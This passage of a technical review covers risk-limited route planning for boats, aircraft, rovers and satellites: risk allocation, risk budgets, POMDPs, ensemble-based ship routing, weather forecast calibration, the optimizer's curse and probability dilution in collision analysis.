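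Sadovsky and Bilimoria's air-traffic method works on this principle. Its forecast is a set of alternative storm patterns, each with a likelihood. A mile inside storms with a combined likelihood of p counts as 1 / (1 − p) miles, which gives the earlier figure of 2.5 miles for a 60% likelihood. Sadovsky and Bilimoria compared their routes with routes that avoid every storm in every pattern, and with a stand-in for current practice, in which planners typically see only the most likely pattern. In one example, their route was shorter than the current-practice route and less exposed to storms. In another it was shorter but more exposed, and in other cases it can be less exposed but longer. They suggest using their route only when it is both shorter and safer. This rule never adds distance, but it excludes a much safer route that is one mile longer.

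Their risk score averages the storm likelihood over all the miles of a path, so it can be much lower than the chance that the flight meets a storm. The 102-mile path mentioned earlier has 23 miles inside a storm with a 60% likelihood and 34 miles inside another with a 10% likelihood, which gives a score of (0.6 × 23 + 0.1 × 34) / 102, or 17%. But the two storms belong to alternative patterns, so at most one of them can occur, and the chance that the flight meets one is 60% + 10% = 70%.

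A planner can use a risk cut-off instead of a weight. In *A Probabilistic Storm Avoidance Concept for En-Route Flight*, Franco, Valenzuela and colleagues made 100 versions of a one-hour storm forecast by randomly shifting each storm cell. They added a margin of 10 nautical miles around the cells and counted how many versions had a cell or its margin over each patch of sky. Any patch at or above a chosen risk level became a no-fly area, and an existing routing program planned routes around these areas. They tested this by simulating 988 flights through a real storm over Germany in June 2017, all on courses that would meet a forecast storm cell. For comparison, they also simulated today's practice, in which a flight keeps to its original route and swerves when it meets a cell.

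| | 10% risk level | 50% | 90% | Today's practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves per flight | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Average delay against today's practice | 48 s | 24 s | 13 s | none |

At the strictest limit, 10%, flights swerved about a third less often and arrived 48 seconds later on a trip of about an hour, but they still averaged 0.67 swerves each. Part of the reason may be that the 100 versions differed only in where the storm cells were, which leaves out uncertainty about how storms grow and decay. The limit also applied to each point on the route separately, so the risk over the whole route could be higher than 10%.

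### From one leg to the whole mission

Suppose a mission has ten legs with unrelated hazards, and the planner allows a 5% chance of failure on each. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the mission fails about 40% of the time.

To keep the whole mission within 5%, the planner can allow 0.5% per leg. Boole's inequality guarantees the result, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

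P[any leg fails] ≤ P[leg 1 fails] + … + P[leg 10 fails] ≤ 10 × 0.5% = 5%

If the hazards on the ten legs are independent, the true chance of failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. The guarantee holds however the hazards are related, but it can make the plan very cautious when they are linked. If one storm would stop the boat on every leg or on none, the mission has only a 0.5% chance of failure, a tenth of the 5% the operator was willing to accept.

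This caution grows with the number of checks. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, calculate that if a mission of N steps must be safe with probability S, with the same limit at every step, each step must be safe with probability (N − 1 + S) / N. For a 95% safe mission, that is 99.5% with ten steps and 99.995% with a thousand. A planner that checks every few seconds can therefore accept almost no risk at any one step. But successive steps mostly share the same risk, since a boat too close to a rock now will probably still be too close in five seconds.

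### Spending the allowance where it helps

Equal shares are also wasteful because taking a risk brings more benefit in some places than others. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) give the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time only at corners, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin there and a wide one elsewhere. Lars Blackmore and colleagues had already used Boole's inequality to split a mission limit into equal shares. Ono and Williams let the shares vary, which they call risk allocation.

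The planner turns each share of the risk limit into a safety margin. If the vehicle's position error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the margin for a share δ is z × σ, where z is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability δ.

Suppose the boat's position error has a standard deviation of 10 metres. Nine of its ten legs each pass a single shoal in open water, and the tenth could take a short cut through a 50-metre gap between rocks. If each leg is allowed a 0.5% risk, the open-water legs need a margin of 25.8 metres. In the middle of the gap, the boat has 25 metres on each side and a 1.24% chance of straying further than that, so the planner has to route it around the rocks. If the planner moves 0.1 percentage points of risk from each open-water leg to the tenth leg, that leg is allowed 1.4% and the boat can take the short cut. The open-water legs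 are left with 0.4% each, which widens their margins by 70 centimetres to 26.5 metres. The total allowance is still 9 × 0.4% + 1.4% = 5%.

Ono and Williams find such trades with a loop. The planner starts by giving each step an equal share of the allowed risk and converts the shares to margins. An ordinary route planner, which doesn't use probabilities, then finds the best route outside the margins. Where the route doesn't touch a margin, the step carries less risk than its share allows, so the planner lowers that share towards the step's actual risk. It divides the savings among the steps where the route touches a margin, and plans again. Each round gives a route at least as good as the last, though the loop can stop short of the best possible allocation.

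In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a second paper from 2008, Ono and Williams compared this loop with two older methods on 237 random problems, each with a 5% limit. One replaces the limit with a simple but very cautious bound. The other, particle control, simulates a sample of random disturbances and chooses controls that fail in few enough of them.

| Method | Control effort | Computing time | Actual failure rate |
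|---|---|---|---|
| Risk allocation | 0.091 | 0.33 s | 3.8% |
| Cautious bound | 0.350 | 0.05 s | under 0.001% |
| Particle control | 0.096 | 212 s | 2.8% |

The cautious bound used almost four times as much effort as risk allocation, and its plan was thousands of times safer than the limit required. Particle control used about as much effort as risk allocation but took over 600 times as long, and it guarantees that a plan meets the risk limit only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

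A route planned without any margins can be very dangerous. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) reports a simulation in which two planners routed a personal aircraft among obstacles. The planner that ignored uncertainty chose a path along the edges of the obstacles, with a 94.1% chance of hitting them.

*Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same kind of margin to replan a rocket's ascent after a fault. It estimates the size of the likely errors from the design of the controller that will correct them, so a controller that corrects errors better allows narrower margins. Each constraint has its own risk limit, however, so anyone who wants a limit for the whole ascent has to add them up.

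### How replanning can defeat the limit

The robot in the last section exceeded its limit because it applied the full limit again when it replanned. If a planner does this before each of ten legs, it can take the full 5% risk on the next leg and plan the rest with no risk. Every plan then meets the limit, but the mission fails 40% of the time.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* that a planner looking N steps ahead can take on N times its intended risk in this way, even if it scales each plan's limit to the length of the plan. They propose a risk budget that the planner uses up as it goes. If the boat starts with 5% and uses 2% on the first leg, it replans with 3%. The amount deducted for each step also includes the risk of an emergency stop from wherever that step leads. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle makes that stop, whose risk has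 already been deducted. For vehicles that run indefinitely, the budget can also grow by a small fixed amount per step.

In simulated driving, Huang and colleagues found that this method stayed within its risk limit without being much safer than required, while the alternatives were either more cautious or exceeded the limit. They also ran it on an autonomous heavy truck. In their guarantee, they count a stationary vehicle as safe, even if something hits it. This is reasonable for a truck in a yard, but not for an aircraft, which can't stop, or a boat, which is still in danger if it stops in front of a storm.

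Wang and Gros instead track the chance of finishing safely from the present position. Suppose a boat's plan has a 95% chance of success overall. The first half carries no risk, and at the halfway point the weather ahead turns out to be either calm or rough, with equal probability. The original plan then has a 99% chance of success in calm weather and 91% in rough weather. A planner that requires 95% at every replan may switch to a riskier plan with a 95% chance in calm weather, but it finds no acceptable plan in rough weather. If it does switch in calm weather and continues with its best available plan, at 91%, in rough weather, its overall success rate drops to 93%.

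Wang and Gros therefore compare each new plan with what the old plan would achieve from the same position. In calm weather the new plan must have a 99% chance of success, and in rough weather 91% is enough. The planner can always meet this requirement by keeping the old plan. To have more room to change course, it can start with a safer plan and accept a slightly lower chance of success at each replan. Starting at 97%, it could reduce the remaining chance of success by about 0.23% of its value at each of nine replans and still finish at 95%. The limit then holds on average over many missions, but an operator in rough weather might still want to know that this particular boat's chance of success has fallen to 91%.

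### Working backwards from the goal

Risk allocation, as Ono and Williams first described it, produces a fixed sequence of controls. Dynamic programming instead produces a policy, which gives the best action for every position the vehicle might reach. The planner starts at the last stage, works out the best action for each position there, and uses those results to solve the stage before it.

This works easily when costs add up from stage to stage, but the chance of failing at any point in a mission doesn't. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, use Boole's inequality again, replacing that chance with the expected number of unsafe stages, which does add up. They then charge a penalty λ for every unsafe stage:

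J_k(x) = min over actions u of E[cost of u + λ × (1 if x is unsafe, otherwise 0) + J_{k+1}(next position)]

For a given λ, the planner solves this backwards and calculates the risk of the resulting policy. It raises λ if the risk is over the limit and lowers λ if the risk is well under. The search usually settles within 10 to 30 rounds. A weighted hazard map also assigns a weight to danger, but here the planner finds the weight that meets a stated limit, so nobody has to guess it.

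On a test map, plans made with risk limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% had actual failure rates of 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. The plans therefore used most of the allowed risk, even though Boole's inequality makes the planner more conservative.

The main application is landing on Mars. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, people on Earth decided whether to correct their course by checking that the chance of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Nobody on Earth can help during the descent, because signals take too long to arrive. When Curiosity landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and a signal took 14. Ono and colleagues simulated a lander that corrects its aim three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, over real terrain with four million possible landing points. The planner minimises how far the rover must then drive to visit its science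 targets.

| Limit on failed landings | Where it aims | Expected drive | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | near target D | 637.8 m | 0.990% |
| 0.1% | near target E | 644.8 m | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | near target E | 645.5 m | 0.0094% |

Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% adds 7 metres of driving and reduces the landing risk by a factor of about 60. The risk falls so far below the limit because the best aiming point moves from D to E, where there are fewer obstacles, and no value of λ gives a policy in between. Choosing randomly between the two policies, as in Otsubo's method, could bring the risk up to the limit and save a few metres of driving on average, but few mission managers would want to justify a random choice after a crash.

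### Planning to learn more

Ono and colleagues assume that the vehicle knows its exact position at each stage. A boat that has only a forecast of the storm's location may do better to find out where the storm is before committing to a route.

Suppose the direct route has a penalty of 10 if the storm misses it and 40 if the storm hits it, with a 40% chance of a hit. The detour has a penalty of 20. The direct route's expected penalty is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22, so a planner that has to choose now takes the detour. If the boat can instead wait three hours, for a penalty of 2, the next report will show where the storm is going. The boat can then go direct if the way is clear and detour otherwise, for an expected penalty of 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 16. Waiting is better only because the report can change the decision. If the report were uninformative, the boat would take the detour anyway, for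 a total penalty of 2 + 20 = 22.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the general form of this problem. The planner keeps a set of probabilities, called a belief, over the possible states of the world. Its actions change the world, and it updates the belief after each observation. It looks for the action with the best expected result, allowing for what it will learn later.

In *Dynamic Routing of Aircraft in the Presence of Adverse Weather* (2017), Balaban, Roychoudhury and colleagues at NASA tested such a planner on simulated flights around thunderstorms. The aircraft crossed a grid of 25-mile squares, moving one square every three minutes. Its own radar updated at every step but became less reliable with distance. Ground radar gave an exact picture, but only every nine minutes. Before each move, the planner spent two or four seconds simulating possible futures. Balaban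 and colleagues compared it with an A* planner that had the same radar and weather model but treated the predicted weather as certain, running each planner 30 times in each of ten scenarios.

With four seconds to plan each move, the POMDP planner averaged fewer moves than the A* planner in nine of the ten scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, the A* planner took an eastern route, changed course several times after a moving front blocked it, and needed 47.9 moves on average, or nearly two and a half hours. The POMDP planner avoided that route, which it had estimated was too likely to close, and needed 19 moves. In the remaining scenario, the POMDP planner put the aircraft into a holding pattern to let a storm pass, but the storm moved more slowly than predicted, and waiting took about 25 minutes longer than flying round it.

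The averages depend heavily on two scenarios. Across all ten, the POMDP planner's mean flights add up to 200.9 moves and the A* planner's to 241.6. Without the two scenarios that most favor the POMDP planner, the totals are 158.9 and 158.0. The difference in safety is more consistent. Each score combines a fixed amount per move with penalties for entering storms, so subtracting the part for moves leaves the storm penalties. The A* planner incurred these penalties in six scenarios, while the POMDP planner had only a very small penalty, in one scenario. In most of these simulations, staying out of storms added little or no flying time, and therefore little fuel use, since airspeed was constant. But the aircraft could only fly north, south, east or west, and real ground radar isn't exact.

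This planner penalizes storms but doesn't limit the chance of entering one. *RAO* (Santana, Thiebaux and Williams, 2016) presents an algorithm for POMDPs with such a limit. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) covers the case where the planner is also unsure which model of the world is correct and can't recover resources, such as battery charge, once it has used them. Its method keeps a set of plausible models and accepts a plan only if the chance of failure is within the limit under every one. If no plan passes, the method returns the least risky one even though it exceeds the limit, so an operator would need to know when this has happened.

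Other work from 2026 makes POMDP planners more cautious or cheaper to run:

- *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three widely used planners to the stage-by-stage form of CVaR (the average of the worst cases). They had lower tail risk than the originals on standard test problems, and the method comes with bounds on the estimation error.
- Pariente (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, applies CVaR only to uncertainty about the present state. If there is a 10% chance that the aircraft is already in a storm with a cost of 100, an ordinary planner charges 10, while one using the worst 10% of cases charges the full 100. Existing planners need only a new cost calculation.
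- *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) saves computing time by checking, while the vehicle is still carrying out one action, whether it can safely skip the next replan.

### Searching over an ensemble forecast

The planners so far use fairly simple models of weather. Nuñez, Wakulicz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware stochastic ship routing using constrained continuous belief tree search*, plan ocean crossings with a detailed model of a real ship and a 50-member ensemble forecast. Their planner grows a tree of possible voyages from the port of departure. In each round it:

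1. picks a branch that looks cheap or that it has explored little;
2. adds a new leg with a chosen speed and heading, using a local estimate of fuel cost that it refines as it goes;
3. calculates fuel use and three safety measures under all 50 members, and discards the leg if it crosses land or if the CVaR of any safety measure is over its threshold;
4. estimates the fuel needed for the rest of the voyage, and updates the averages along the branch.

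The safety measures are how many times per hour the hull slams into the waves, water comes over the deck, and the propeller comes out of the water.

Nuñez and colleagues compared a cautious planner with one that used average weather on a voyage of about 3,250 nautical miles from near the British Virgin Islands to Nantes in France. The cautious version limited the average of the worst 25% of ensemble members, while the other planned for the average weather across the ensemble. They ran each version 30 times and scored the routes on the control forecast, which neither had used. The cautious routes burned an average of 248.1 tonnes of fuel, about 1.2% more than the 245.2 tonnes for the other routes, and had lower and less variable rates of all three problems.

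That is a small trade-off for a calmer passage, but the evidence comes from one voyage in one fortnight of weather. The 30 runs differ because the search is random, so they provide little evidence of how the result would vary from storm to storm. The control forecast is also a forecast, not a record of the weather that occurred.

The study's larger fuel savings came from a better search method rather than from planning for tail risk. On three other ocean routes, the tree search used between 2.5% and about 13% less fuel than two other search methods, but all the planners in those comparisons worked with averages (a CVaR over 100% of cases). When Nuñez and colleagues tightened the safety setting in steps from 100% of cases to the worst 1%, fuel use tended to rise on the Atlantic route and showed no clear trend on the Pacific route, where the weather was probably steadier.

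The safety thresholds apply to each leg, so the method doesn't limit the risk of the whole voyage. When the CVaR setting for fuel is below 100%, the planner calculates a CVaR for each leg and adds them up. The sum overstates the voyage's fuel risk if different members are the worst on different legs.

### Computing time, guarantees and realism

| Method | Computing time | What the risk limit covers | Main simplification |
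|---|---|---|---|
| Risk allocation (Ono and Williams) | 0.33 s | Whole mission | Simple motion and bell-curve errors |
| Dynamic programming (Ono and colleagues) | about 3 minutes for a Mars landing | Whole mission | Position known exactly at each stage |
| POMDP (Balaban and colleagues) | 2 to 4 s per move | No limit, only a penalty | Coarse grid, exact ground radar |
| Ensemble tree search (Nuñez and colleagues) | 5 minutes | Each leg | Real weather resembles one of 50 members |

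The computation times come from different problems on different computers, so they can be compared only roughly. The two methods that guarantee a risk limit for the whole mission rely on a simple model of the world. The ship planner models its vehicle and the weather most realistically but gives the weakest guarantee. Dynamic programming partly avoids long computation times during the mission, because a planner can calculate the policy in advance and store it as a table that even a slow spacecraft computer can read.

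The robot planner in *RCSP* simulates many possible movements of nearby obstacles, ranks its options by CVaR, and checks the chosen command before carrying it out. It took 536 milliseconds per decision and had no collisions in 60 simulated runs, while a conventional planner took 21 milliseconds and collided every time. A version that used a plain average instead of CVaR had only one collision in 60 runs, but a version without the final check had 28, so most of the benefit came from simulating obstacle movements and checking the command, and very little from the risk measure. On a public benchmark, two established planners did better than the one in *RCSP*.

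Any method that counts simulated outcomes needs many more simulations when the risk limit is strict. If a route is safe in all 51 members of an ensemble, and each member is an independent sample of the possible weather, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence. Showing that a route meets a 1% limit takes about 300 members without a failure, and a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of members, the ship planner's five minutes would become about five hours with 3,000 members, and a new forecast would probably be available before it finished.

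## How far can the estimated risk of a route be trusted?

A planner that reports a 2% risk has usually counted bad outcomes in a set of simulated voyages or calculated the figure from a model of the forecast's errors. The actual share of such voyages that end badly may be quite different. The sample of forecasts may be too small, or the planner may have picked the route because its estimated risk was low by chance. A very uncertain forecast can also make a danger look unlikely, and the figure leaves out any hazard that nobody modelled.

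### What fifty forecasts can show

A route that is safe in all of about 50 independent forecasts could still have a true risk of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. If the risk were 5.8%, all 50 forecasts would be safe 5% of the time. One bad outcome in 50 gives an estimated risk of 2%, but the true risk could be as high as 9%. The boat's southern detour, which met a gale in 3 of 51 ensemble members, could have a true risk of nearly 15%.

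Ensemble members aren't fully independent because they generally share a weather model and a set of observations, and an error in either shifts them all the same way. Fifty members therefore contain less information than 50 independent forecasts. If they are equivalent to only 15, a route that is safe in every member could still have a true risk of 18%. Shared errors don't make the estimated risk too low on average, but they make an estimate of zero weaker evidence that the route is safe.

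Poor calibration can make the estimated risk too low on average. Suppose gale force is three standard deviations above the ensemble's mean wind speed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble implies a 0.13% chance of a gale. But if the ensemble's spread is only two-thirds of the typical forecast error, gale force is actually two standard deviations away, and the chance is 2.3%, about 17 times higher. Too much spread makes the estimate too high, and the planner takes detours it doesn't need.

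### Calibration for extreme weather

An ensemble forecast can realistically have about two-thirds of the spread it needs to match its errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of air temperature over land in 2022. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had 65–70% of the needed spread at short lead times and about 88% at five days. The paper compared it with two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and with a recalibrated version of the ECMWF ensemble, focusing on heat that broke the local record for the month and hour.

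| Forecast | Records observed for every 100 forecast, 3 days ahead | Share of observed records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 148 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, recalibrated | 72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 94–96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 97 | 9–17% |

The first column compares the sum of all the forecast probabilities with what happened, so it accounts for false alarms as well as misses. On this measure, both AI ensembles were close to calibrated, while the ECMWF ensemble gave record heat about two-thirds of the probability it should have. The second column is harder to interpret. The outcome is above every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble about 2% of the time, but the share is higher on days when a record fell, because selecting extreme outcomes makes any forecast look too low.

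In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's at lead times of two to ten days, including for heat, cold and wind well beyond previous records. The AI ensembles did better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin beyond the record. For wind, their advantage shrank at longer lead times and larger margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn that a forecast can score better in the extremes even when its probabilities add up to too many or too few events.

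The two studies seem to disagree about how well the ECMWF ensemble predicts record heat. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The studies checked the forecasts against different datasets of past weather, and the second looked at temperatures further above the old records. In a separate test on single forecasts, Van Velthoven and colleagues showed that changing only the reference dataset can reverse the ranking of the models. Someone correcting a planner's hazard estimates might therefore raise them with one dataset and lower them with another.

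*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends heavily on the metric, that the models contain similar amounts of information, and that most of the difference comes from calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) made the forecasts statistically comparable before comparing them, and found AI forecasts the most informative about extremes in most settings. Earlier work had suggested that AI models were worse than physics-based ones at predicting record-breaking weather, but it mostly tested single forecasts from models trained to predict the average outcome, and such forecasts rarely reach the extremes.

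These results are somewhat encouraging for planning aircraft or road vehicle routes. They are less useful for boats, because both ensemble studies covered only land, in a single year, and neither included waves.

### Choosing the lowest figure

Suppose a planner compares ten routes, each with a true risk of 2%, and tests each on its own 50 independent forecasts. Each route has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of showing no bad outcomes, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 99% (1 − 0.64¹⁰). The planner then picks a route with none and reports its risk as zero.

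The choice itself does no harm here, because the routes are equally risky. But if one of the ten had a true risk of only 1%, a planner picking at random among the routes with an estimated risk of zero would choose it only about one time in six.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose error was favourable, so its true value is, on average, lower than estimated. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it would average about 1.5, and with thirty about 2, so a planner that searches more routes overstates the safety of the route it chooses by more.

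The optimizer's curse remains when some options really are better than others. When the true values are one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard errors. Smith and Winkler first published this average as 0.22, then issued a correction in 2007 because a simulation error had made their figures for this case too low.

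Real planners usually test all their routes on the same ensemble. If one storm would hit all ten routes or none, the chance of seeing a zero drops back to 36%. If different storms threaten different routes, the chance is closer to 99%. Sharing a sample still doesn't remove the bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies the case where several models are tested on the same data, and the winner's apparent performance is again too high.

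More forecasts reduce the size of the error but don't prevent it. With 3,000 independent forecasts per route, the lowest of the ten figures would typically be about 1.6%, much closer to 2%, but the chance of it falling below 2% would still be over 99%. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the general point that the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows.

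Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with what was known beforehand. Suppose similar routes have had an average risk of 2%, and the planner gives this record as much weight as 100 forecasts. A route with no bad outcomes in 50 new forecasts then gets a risk of (2 + 0) / (100 + 50), or 1.3%. The corrected estimate is only as good as the past record, which an operator in unfamiliar water may not have.

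The planner could also add a margin for uncertainty. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses a margin proportional to the uncertainty of each cost estimate. A route planner could compare upper limits on risk instead of averages. A route with no bad outcomes in 50 forecasts would have an upper limit of 5.8%, and one with none in 500 would have an upper limit of 0.6%. If every route has the same number of forecasts, the ranking doesn't change, but the operator no longer sees a risk of zero.

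The simplest check is to test the chosen route on forecasts that weren't used to choose it. In the ten-route example, the winning route had an estimated risk of zero, but it would get zero again in only 36% of such tests. A later run of the same weather model is only a partial substitute, since it may repeat the earlier run's errors.

### How a worse forecast can make a route look safer

A forecast puts a storm cell 15 km from a straight route, and the cell is dangerous within 10 km. If the forecast error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the computed risk is

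risk = Φ((10 − 15) / σ) − Φ((−10 − 15) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The last column of the table takes a storm that really will pass directly over the route, and gives the chance that the forecast would push the computed risk above a 10% limit.

| Forecast error, σ | Computed risk | Result with a 10% limit | Direct hits the limit would catch |
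|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 16% | rejected | 99.9% |
| 20 km | 30% | rejected | 91% |
| 100 km | 8% | accepted | none |

Increasing the forecast error σ from 5 to 20 km raises the computed risk, because the storm could easily be closer to the route than forecast. With an error of 100 km, the storm could be almost anywhere in a band hundreds of kilometres wide, so it is unlikely to be within 10 km of the route. Once σ exceeds about 80 km, the computed risk stays below 10% even if the forecast puts the storm exactly on the route, so a planner using such a forecast would accept every route past this storm.

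Satellite operators calculate the chance that two objects will collide from uncertain estimates of their orbits. Past a certain point, worse tracking data make the calculated chance smaller, which operators call probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) found in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that when the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined radius, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss, even if they are about to collide. Uncertainties that large are normal, since satellites are metres across and tracking errors are often hundreds of metres.

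Even a low risk limit can miss collisions when the uncertainty is large. Balch and colleagues tested a threshold that NASA had used for high-risk encounters, a computed collision probability of 0.044%. With an uncertainty of ten times the two objects' combined radius, it would catch 91% of head-on collisions. At twenty times it would catch 65%, and above about 34 times it would catch none. If the combined radius is 5 metres, no warning is possible until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres.

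Their false confidence theorem generalizes the problem. Let θ be the true value of some unknown quantity, such as the position of the storm, and suppose a method turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution for it. Then for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A of possible values such that

θ is not in A, and P[the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α] ≥ p

There is always a false statement to which the method will almost certainly assign a probability close to 1. The proof uses a small interval around the true value. A continuous distribution puts little probability in a small enough interval, so it gives nearly all of its probability to the false statement that the value lies outside it.

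Most such statements, like one about whether a storm is within a millimetre of a certain point, have no practical importance. The problem is serious when the dangerous region is small compared with the uncertainty, as it is for satellites and for a 10 km storm cell with a 100 km forecast error. Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that probabilities add up to one. Any probability not given to "collision" goes to "no collision", so the calculation cannot show that the data are too poor to tell.

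### Is the diluted figure wrong?

A low estimated risk does not necessarily mean that a route is safe. If the forecasts are calibrated, a storm forecast to be 15 km from the route, with an error of 100 km, will come within 10 km of it in about 8% of such cases. But the figure is low mainly because storms are small compared with the area they could be in, and a better forecast might show that a particular storm is heading straight for the route.

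Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that even this defence depends on an assumption. The standard collision probability treats every possible miss distance and direction as equally likely before the data arrive. If some are more common than others, the calculated probability may not match how often collisions happen. An archive of past forecasts can test the assumption for storms, but too few satellites have collided to test it in orbit.

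Some statisticians prefer to change the calculation. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites with a combined radius of 2 units and a true distance of 1.99, so that they only just collide. The standard method gave higher confidence in a miss as the measurements got noisier. Their alternative gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of the simulations. When the measured distance was 5 and the measurement error 2.5, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, compared with about 5% for the standard method.

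The 22% is how often satellites exactly 2 units apart would appear to be at least 5 apart. It measures how compatible the data are with a collision, which is a sensible basis for a warning. But it isn't the long-run frequency of a collision, so a planner can't multiply it by the loss from a crash to get an expected loss, or use it to calculate CVaR.

NASA's collision-avoidance specialists Hejduk, Snow and Newman agreed about the problem but rejected the proposed solution. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, they compare a diluted probability with knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are unlikely to be side by side, but only because the car park is large. A low probability calculated from poor data therefore does not support any conclusion about safety. The specialists still recommend treating it like any other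 low probability and leaving the satellite where it is.

Their main reason is that the alternatives would require action more often. They counted how many of about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft would require action one day ahead under each method. The standard probability flagged 33. A method based on how high the probability could get if the data improved flagged 75. A third method, which requires the edge of the uncertainty region to stay clear of the spacecraft, flagged 335. Manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks.

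But the standard method also misses many collisions. Morris and colleagues later estimated that a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch 71%, 39% and 70% of collisions with tracked objects for three NASA missions. They estimated that a test that presumes a collision unless there is enough evidence against it could catch 99.99%, but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. A much looser version of this test, they add, would still catch at least as many collisions as the current method. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements are purely theoretical and don't address practical questions.

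How far NASA's argument applies to a route depends on what happens if the planner does nothing. A satellite would stay in its orbit and keep working, while a boat would stay in harbour, away from the storm, and a new forecast would probably arrive within hours. An inconclusive risk estimate is therefore a better reason to keep a boat in harbour than to move a satellite, unless the delay is itself dangerous.

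### Hazards that nobody modelled

If the planner has no model of a hazard, that hazard adds nothing to the computed risk. Suppose the boat's planner calculates a 1% risk from storms and shoals, but floating debris, which isn't in the model, disables 2% of boats. The real risk is about 3%, and running 3,000 forecasts instead of 50 would only make the 1% estimate more precise. Similarly, a driverless car's planner with no estimate of water depth gives a flooded street the same risk as a dry one.

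A satellite's estimated collision risk can leave out most of the debris that could hit it. Hejduk and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 pieces of debris at least 1 cm across, big enough to end most missions, of which the catalogue at the time contained about 22,000. About 95% of potential collisions therefore could not be predicted. A new radar was expected to make the catalogue three to ten times larger and increase the number of predicted close approaches by a similar factor, which would raise the computed risk even though the number of objects in orbit had not changed.

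Comparing the total computed risk with the fleet's actual failures can reveal that the estimates leave something out. If 500 voyages each have a computed risk of 1%, about five should fail, and fifteen failures would be very unlikely to be chance. But this comparison takes hundreds of voyages and shows only that the estimates are too low. Someone still has to investigate the failures to find the cause.

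### Recalibration

Recalibration uses the errors in past forecasts to correct new ones. Wessel and colleagues used a common technique that corrects an ensemble's average and spread and turns the result into a bell curve. It improved the score for record heat by 14% for the ECMWF ensemble and by 21% and 24% for the two AI ensembles. But their table above shows that the forecasts went from predicting too few records to predicting too many. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the bell curve puts too much probability in the extremes.

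Forecasts of rare events are generally harder to correct than forecasts of ordinary conditions, because there are few past examples to use. The correction for extremes therefore depends largely on the shape of the curve someone chose. Correcting the wind separately at each point can also lose the information in the original ensemble members about which points have gales at the same time. A planner needs that information to estimate the risk of a whole route.

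The computed route risks could be recalibrated directly, but only with a record of failures. A fleet that makes 500 voyages at a true risk of 2% per voyage should have about ten failures, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A true risk of 1% or 3% could easily produce a count in that range.

### Allowing for errors in the probabilities

A distributionally robust constraint requires a plan to meet its risk limit under every probability distribution in some set around the forecast. CVaR does something like this by reweighting the ensemble members. But if no member has a storm on the route, the estimated risk stays at zero whatever weights the planner uses.

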